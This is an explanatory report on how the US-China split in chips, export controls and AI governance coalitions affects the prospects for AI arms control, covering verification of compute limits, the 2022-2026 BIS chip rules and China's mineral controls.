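# How the split into rival technology and governance blocs affects the prospects for AI arms control

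## What is being divided, and what AI arms control would require

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and for most of a decade both have been cutting commercial ties between their technology industries. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Beijing keeps out foreign internet platforms and invests in domestic substitutes. Other states, many of which buy from both, face pressure to choose one supplier or maintain ties with both.

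Over the same years, researchers and some officials have argued that the most capable AI systems carry dangers that no state can contain by regulating only its own companies. They worry that AI could help terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, that machines could make errors in a military crisis, and that people could lose control of the systems. AI arms control means agreements between states that restrain how AI is built, tested or used, or that reduce the danger from it. Both hotlines and binding limits count. Whether the separation of the two countries makes such agreements harder or easier to reach depends partly on what is separating and how far.

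### Decoupling, de-risking and bifurcation

Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of trade, investment, research or data ties between two economies. Stanford FSI's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* uses the word for growing separation between two technology ecosystems that had been closely linked for two decades. De-risking is a milder policy in which a government keeps trading with a rival but spreads its purchases, as the European Union does when it diversifies its imports away from China. Bifurcation is an outcome in which one global system of technology or rules has become two largely separate ones.

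*China and the US might not be decoupling*, from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, argues that technology can split while ordinary trade continues, with two ecosystems forming in only a few key technologies. China began blocking Western digital platforms well before the first Trump administration imposed its tariffs in 2018, and Chinese factories kept supplying American shops. The trade that continues may still change direction, though. SUERF's *Decoupling without de-globalisation* found that trade increasingly follows political alliances, measured for instance by votes at the United Nations. A bloc here is a group of states that share suppliers, standards or rules with one great power and limit their ties to its rival. In the study's simulations, the median country in the US bloc would do better economically in the Chinese bloc, and vice versa, so economic self-interest cannot be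 the only thing that sorts countries into blocs.

Separation is also a matter of degree. *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Bateman 2022), a framework for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a range of outcomes, from a world split into distinct technological spheres centred on each power to one where ties stabilise and most of the global supply chain survives. In the foreword, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether a "partial" separation meant severing 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent, and reported that there was no agreed answer in Washington. Restrictions can also be uneven across companies. When Bateman wrote, the United States had placed heavy restrictions on two Chinese technology firms, SenseTime and Hytera, but no single restriction applied to both. Huawei faced nearly all the restrictions placed on those two firms, as well as some of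 its own.

Bateman sorted American opinion into three camps. Restrictionists see the technology relationship with China as a contest that China tends to win, and want to curtail it sharply. Cooperationists think the relationship mostly benefits the United States. Centrists, including Bateman, see mixed costs and benefits and prefer narrow controls combined with heavy investment at home. He feared that even modest restrictions could set off a spiral of retaliation and pre-emption that neither government intended. Some ties have lasted, however. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China became the largest source of research collaborators for American scientists in 2017 and has remained so, even though the two governments cooperate far less on AI than their universities do.

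### The technology stack

An AI system depends on a long chain of suppliers called the technology stack. The bottom layer is chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the EU's security studies institute (EUISS), estimates that manufacturers use ASML machines for roughly 90% of all semiconductors. The next layer is the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI processors, while only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Data centres house the chips and supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The remaining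 layers are software, the models and the applications built on them. The lower layers have many choke points, stages with so few suppliers that they can cut others off or observe what they buy. The upper layers are much more dispersed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, and a finished model is a file that can be copied. American export controls, laws that require a government licence before listed goods or services may go to certain countries or users, therefore apply mainly to chips and equipment. In November 2026, however, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls extended them to remote use of what it calls "super intelligence" chips (BIS, 2026). "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official name for advanced AI since 2026 and does not imply a system beyond human ability.

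### A ladder of agreements

Proposals for AI arms control fall roughly into four ascending levels: communication channels, rules on use, shared testing and notification, and limits on training or compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar staged approach, in which the United States and China would start by monitoring AI developments and sharing information, then set up secure lines between senior officials, and eventually negotiate a ban on training above a set threshold.

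The rungs differ in how much each state must find out about the other. Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. It does not include enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, treats detecting a violator and stopping or punishing one as separate tasks.

**Communication channels** need hardly any verification. They are confidence-building measures, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes as aiming to lower risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits or reductions. Each side can tell whether the other answers a hotline call, though not whether its account of an accident is complete. A hotline may still prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives no assurance about what the other side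 is building.

**Rules on use** limit what AI may do. The most common example is a requirement that a person control the use of force. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed on something close to this in 2026, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. To check such a rule, inspectors would have to establish what the software inside a weapon can do. Under the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that nobody can easily confirm which model a weapons platform runs, because its operators can change the software. An inspection would therefore prove little about what the platform runs the next day.

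*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a partial answer. It proposes "verification zone" inspections, in which outsiders examine only enough of the software to see that AI cannot reach certain functions, such as firing. The owner would not have to open the whole system, but someone would still have to guard against later changes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) considered bans on particular military uses more plausible than a broad ban on AI, provided that each party has reasons to accept the terms and that compliance can be checked. The second condition is hard to meet here. Baker and colleagues observe that small models may be enough for narrow military tasks, so counting chips in large data centres would often miss them. Rules on use sit low on the ladder because they require little restraint in development, but they are still difficult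 to put into practice.

**Shared testing and notification** would require developers or governments to test powerful models for agreed dangers and to tell the other side about results, new models or incidents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three problems with testing a rival's model. The testers must have the model the rival actually uses, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could help with the first two, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The third problem also remains because the science of evaluation is immature.

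The United States and China do not yet test for the same things either. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Chinese evaluations give less attention to capabilities that bear on national security and more to politically sensitive content. The two countries would have to agree on a common test before any results could be checked. Notification covers only what a state admits to having. Baker and colleagues note that examining a company's public products reveals nothing about models it keeps for internal or military use.

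**Limits on training or compute** are the most demanding. Drafters commonly state the limit as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs, used to train one model. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the threshold above which training is forbidden ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims. Two concern the computing that a state declares: that its models and their outputs were produced as it says, and that those models have the required properties. The other two concern what it might conceal: that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that there are no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips large enough for a violation. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that was least well verified.

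*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, contrasts data centres with nuclear plants. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operator has enriched uranium, but inspectors inside a declared data centre have no such physical trace to tell permitted computations from forbidden ones. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as one way around this. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier reruns part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The two then check whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think building the trusted facility would itself be difficult.

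Hidden sites are a different problem, and they make a low limit on training compute much harder to police than a high one. If an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Reaching 10²⁷ within a year would take around 80,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable, since it draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or a hospital, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. A determined cheat could still evade a high limit, because the same analysis cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and advances in distributed training may let several smaller sites work as one. The figure of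 10,000 rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could soon begin using the measures that rely on people, though nobody knows how well these would work against a loyal workforce. The chip and sensor methods could give stronger evidence, but they need substantial research before they can resist cheating. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view and add that physical inspection can often replace missing technology, if governments allow it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest widely used nuclear verification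 systems, although weaker predecessors had failed seriously. On that basis, it expressed "qualified optimism" about verifying rules on highly compute-intensive AI.

### The security dilemma and zero-sum competition

Two states may both want restraint and still fail to achieve it. When one builds up its strength for protection, the other sees a threat and does the same, leaving both less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In AI, the fear is that a state that slows down alone will fall behind. Baker and colleagues add that slowing down may not even protect it, since an uncontrolled system or a weapon made with a rival's model could still harm it.

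The table below shows this structure. The numbers are illustrative and only rank the outcomes, with 4 as the best. The United States' score comes first.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, when mutual restraint would have given each of them 3. Verification can change this. If each side can see the other start to race and can respond quickly, neither can count on keeping the payoff of 4 from racing alone for long, so the practical choice is between restraint by both and racing by both. The threat to respond matters because, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes, no outside authority compels states to obey an arms control agreement. States mostly rely on reciprocity instead.

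In a zero-sum competition, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. No outcome can be better for both sides than another, so a treaty has no joint gain to secure. War on the Rocks, a defence policy journal, points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. People who describe AI as a "race" tend to assume it is zero-sum, with one winner and everyone else a loser. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025) questions this assumption.

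The historical record suggests that agreement is possible but not likely. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and concluded that success depends on desirability, meaning a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it, and feasibility, meaning the social and political conditions for restraint. In the edition published by their think tank, CNAS (2022), they write that arms control is the exception among states and is hardest to arrange in the intense rivalries that most need it. Some restraint has nonetheless come from tacit understandings.

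The separation of the two technology systems makes agreement harder to reach. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), a commentary in Australia's *The Strategist*, notes that Washington would be asking Beijing to help build controls on dangerous AI while enforcing chip controls aimed at China, and considers Chinese agreement unlikely on those terms. Separation could affect the prospects for a treaty in several ways, not all of them necessarily harmful. It may change how much each power thinks it loses when the other gains, how willing each is to admit inspectors, and what technical means of verification are available once chips come from two supply chains. Dependence on a rival's suppliers may be a source of leverage, which separation would change. Separation may also affect diplomacy, which needs forums both powers will join and language both will sign.

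## How the two technology stacks are being separated

Washington began by restricting the lower, hardware layers of the stack, where a few firms control supply, and has since extended its controls to the computing services that run on that hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed its rules on AI chips every year since 2022, sometimes loosening them. Beijing started earlier by funding domestic substitutes, and has more recently imposed export controls on minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

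### American chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad export control rule on chips on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking machinery, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In a later notice, BIS said the rule aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

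The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Only dense operations count, which excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP hardly changes. The 2022 threshold was 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

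At first a chip needed a licence only if it passed that threshold and also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density (performance relative to the chip's area). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

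The 2023 revision also required licences for more than 40 destinations beyond China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though BIS would normally approve sales to those that were not under an American arms embargo. It also covered any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. BIS could do this through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Because nearly every advanced chip depends on American tools or software at some stage, the rule lets Washington restrict sales between two foreign companies.

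In December 2024 BIS added eight categories of controlled goods and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). They cover the high-bandwidth memory used in AI processors, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) placed new checks on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and on the firms that package the chips. A foundry now had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless the facts about its designer or the chip showed otherwise.

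The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the widest American scheme, would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but it never came into operation. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exemptions for 18 allies and partners, caps for many other countries and a presumption of denial for the most sensitive ones. Large American and allied operators could have built data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

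The same rule contained the only export control that Washington has written specifically for AI models. It covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS would have refused export licences by default for every destination outside the favoured group. The control did not cover models whose developers publish the weights.

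In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS also published guidance warning that the use of Huawei's Ascend processors, the best-known Chinese AI chips, "risks violating" American export law (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Earlier measures had kept American chips out of China, whereas the guidance discouraged companies outside China from buying Chinese chips, which is closer to building a bloc.

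Trade negotiations then began to affect the controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, after talks with Beijing, BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same total processing performance (TPP), but its memory is larger and faster.

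BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into law. For exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that American customers have enough of the same product, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must name remote users in China and several other countries. The United States also charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the country on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments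 to China* (2026).

In a BIS statement (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is an argument against full separation, since it assumes that the United States gains when Chinese developers keep using American chips. But BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Tolomia (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that overseas units of Chinese companies still needed licences.

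### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Companies that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent computing time on them. As BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this rise to data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers. The arrangement appeared lawful because the chips stayed outside China and their owners were not Chinese.

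A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of that route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies from restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these countries as Macau and 24 destinations under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

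The threshold of 12 million is low by industry standards. An H100 rates about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach it, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate of about 750. Nvidia's newer B200 rates around 36,000, so about 330 are enough. The limit will become stricter as hardware improves unless BIS raises it.

At the rate of useful work assumed in the previous section, 750 H100s would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is about a tenth of the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, but it is within the range of training limits in treaty proposals. The Diffusion Rule also let exporters send any one recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

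An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. The count covers "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked to work as a single pool. This should catch a large training run, since its chips must constantly exchange results. It may be less effective against inference, the everyday running of a finished model, because independent machines can answer separate requests. A Chinese firm could in principle rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Law firms also describe the count differently. Katten refers to compute supplied to a single restricted company, whereas WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests that their access is added together.

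BIS treats a subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule can also cover a data centre whose customer has no Chinese owner, if that customer uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rented 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for a bank in Beijing, its supplier would apparently need a licence. The rule therefore restricts some access to models as well as to hardware.

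Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns or controls those customers. If a data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that takes on enough Chinese business after delivery needs authorisation for the change, even if it played no part in the original export. The chips stay under American jurisdiction even if they are built into a foreign-made server.

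Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those behind online shops and video feeds, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that the explanatory text seems to give these operators only the same 90 days, contradicting the rule itself.

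The rule also restricts chips by destination. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will reach prohibited users. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where shipments had needed licences since 2023. All of these countries trade heavily with both the United States and China.

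US export rules also treat chip designers differently depending on their country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the ways a foundry can rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted, so a designer's location now matters more. Companies from Taiwan and two groups of countries friendly to the United States can qualify as "authorized" designers, but Israeli companies cannot. The law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any Israeli company that BIS has not separately approved.

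BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Access from China to closed American models now depends largely on the companies that run them, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. The licence requirement applies to hardware sent abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese customer who rents chips inside the United States.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service its regulations did not cover, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, and that the bill has not become law. BIS also now maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. It considers a chip to be exported "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than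 half of the data centre's compute, even if someone else owns the chip. National Law Review mocks the idea that companies had been subject to this ban without noticing.

### China's self-reliance programme and mineral controls

China's drive to make its own chips began before the American controls. The central government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. Huawei designs AI processors, and the foundry SMIC makes advanced chips without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that ASML is barred from selling to China. SMIC has to print fine patterns by exposing each wafer several times on older equipment, which costs more and produces more defective chips.

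Chinese chipmakers need customers as well as money, but engineers prefer Nvidia, so the government has also discouraged purchases of foreign chips. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report relayed in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted firms to favour Chinese processors for inference. This division makes technical sense because training needs thousands of chips to work closely together and benefits from Nvidia's mature software, while inference can run on weaker chips with looser connections. The division also gives domestic manufacturers a protected market in which to improve.

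China's main export controls concern minerals. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric vehicles and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. In April 2025 Beijing began to require case-by-case licences to export seven of the metals. In October it added five more, along with processing technology. It also claimed authority for the first time over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, an approach that resembles the American foreign direct product rule. A manufacturer in a third country could therefore need permission from Washington for the chips in a product and from Beijing for the magnets.

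Beijing paused most of the October measures the following month, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate order from December 2024 covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in semiconductors and defence systems. Beijing has also paused part of that order, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

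| Chinese control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (December 2024) | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |

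Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the latest pause showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund read it more narrowly in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noting that the licensing system remains in place and that the new expiry date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. Her reading fits the table better, because Beijing has kept the legal framework and can restart the paused controls by letting the suspension expire, which may give it some bargaining power.

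### How far the separation has gone

Sales of the best chips suggest the two systems are already far apart. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Licensed sales to China of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, made up $2.4 billion, or about 2%. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The halt may not last. Nvidia's August forecast also assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, but sales there reached $2.4 billion that quarter.

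Chinese import restrictions were also an obstacle. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but CNA reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips had already arrived. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

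The reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales seems too small to cover the 600,000 cards in Hong Kong. An eight-card H200 server sold for about $900,000 on China's unofficial market in late October, roughly three times its price a year before. At the earlier price, each card, including its share of the server, would have cost around $37,500. The reported sales would then cover some 64,000 cards, which is close to the total if several companies received 10,000 each. At the same price, the cards in Hong Kong would be worth more than $20 billion. Most of them probably do not appear in that quarter's sales, either because Nvidia booked them earlier or because it has not yet counted them as sold. Anyone measuring separation could therefore be off by a factor of nine, depending on whether they count revenue or chips.

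The price rise also suggests that Chinese chips are not good substitutes for the H200, since buyers would otherwise have had little reason to pay triple for a design two generations behind Nvidia's newest. CNA says Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200's capabilities, especially for training. Chinese manufacturers may still be gaining ground in inference, where the government has steered demand towards them, but the high price of one scarce foreign chip would not show this.

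The separation is much weaker for less powerful American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These are only orders, and Beijing could block them too, but they are worth more than fourteen times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. Chinese companies were still planning to rely on an American supplier for much of their computing, at a performance level Washington permits.

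Smuggled chips are harder to count. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China, were offered there for more than 20 million yuan each, so some have evidently entered the country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the company Megaspeed was involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China. Neither the prices nor the allegations show how many chips were smuggled in.

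Renting may have been the largest channel. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, The Vanguard USA reports. Even the lower figure is more than four times the annualised value of the licensed Hopper sales. The estimate is at best a rough guide to Chinese renting, because the rule also puts new licence requirements on countries with many other customers. Kress expected no loss of overall revenue, because customers elsewhere with unmet demand would buy the chips. If she is right, the rule could move a great deal of compute away from Chinese users with no visible effect on Nvidia's overall revenue.

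Models move between the two blocs more easily than chips. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone in the United States can download and adapt, and Chinese developers can do the same with American open models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its own tests placed it close to OpenAI's o1, a closed model fully released only the month before. This shows that a Chinese laboratory under chip controls could come close to a leading American model, so capabilities had not separated as much as hardware. However, a developer's own benchmark results are weak evidence of general ability, and one release is not enough to establish how large the gap is almost two years later.

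Research ties have also lasted, and American scientists still have more collaborators in China than in any other country. But co-authorship data lag because papers appear months or years after the work begins, and they cover all of science, not only AI. They also omit unpublished work by companies and military laboratories, which probably includes the most sensitive AI research.

The measures disagree partly because some are based on where a chip is and others on who uses it. A processor in Johor, Malaysia, counts as a Malaysian import even if a company in Beijing uses it every day, and an unused H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as an export to China. The separation in advanced chips looks nearly complete when measured by location, but it was much less complete when measured by use until November 2026. Its extent by use now depends on how many data centres apply for licences before the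 February deadline and how many licences BIS grants. An arms control count of the chips on Chinese territory would have missed much of the computing available to Chinese developers.

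## How governments describe and build rival systems of AI governance

The US government wants other countries to buy American AI, and the Chinese government wants worldwide rules that give developing countries a larger say. Neither describes a divided world as its aim, but both have gathered partners of their own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an AI organisation that China had proposed. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains.

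### The American position

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treats AI as a race for global dominance and favours removing rules that slow American developers. Its international chapter asks officials to export every layer of the technology stack to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, because those countries might otherwise buy from a rival. It also asks officials to tighten export controls, press allies to adopt similar ones and counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations. The plan criticises many international efforts for producing burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct.

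An executive order issued the same day created a programme to pursue the export goal. Groups of companies propose complete packages, which must include chips and data-centre capacity, data systems, models, security measures and applications for a particular field. The Commerce Department chooses priority packages, which can then receive federal financing and diplomatic help. Changing supplier would be costly for a government that ran its hospitals or schools on such a package, so the programme could tie buyers to the United States more firmly than chip sales alone would.

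Pax Silica is the State Department's main coalition for AI supply chains. At its launch in December 2025, the department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and did not mean to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *Pax Silica*, from South Korea's public broadcaster KBS World, more bluntly calls it an American-led supply network to counter China. Both sources list Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as founders alongside the United States, but only KBS World includes Britain. It adds that the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing.

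The Emirates later joined the coalition and, on 15 November 2026, signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and Britain. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the ten to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technologies and to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including groups on supply chains, AI adoption and "SI security and resilience". The declaration does not name China. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, notes that it defines sensitive technologies partly by the military or economic advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from them. A footnote records that some signatories still call the technology artificial intelligence rather than SI.

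The coalition is looser than its founding texts suggest. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to the two tightest choke points in the chip supply chain (ASML and TSMC), did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore did sign, on the same day that the Commerce Department released the rule on rented compute, which requires a licence for chips bound for Singapore. American officials evidently regard Singapore both as a partner in protecting the supply chain and as a place where chips leak out of it.

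American officials have consistently refused global regulation of AI since Trump returned to office. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump repeated the refusal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told the other leaders, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted that it had "some bad elements" needing careful management. Interfax-Ukraine reported that he said he opposed regulation because the United States did not want to destroy the technology's potential.

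Taken literally, "anything to control or stifle" would rule out a compute limit agreed with China alone as well as one agreed at the United Nations. But Trump was speaking in public, and his officials were in talks with Beijing that same week about ways to warn each other of AI accidents. The administration seems to object more to permanent institutions and limits on development than to bilateral arrangements that leave development alone. That leaves room for communication channels, and perhaps shared testing, from the ladder of agreements in the first section.

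### The Chinese position

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the initiative, China asks states to respect each other's sovereignty and laws, to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to keep them under human control. It asks the major powers to be prudent about military AI. China also opposes drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups and using technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. The last passage described American export controls, then a year old, without mentioning the United States.

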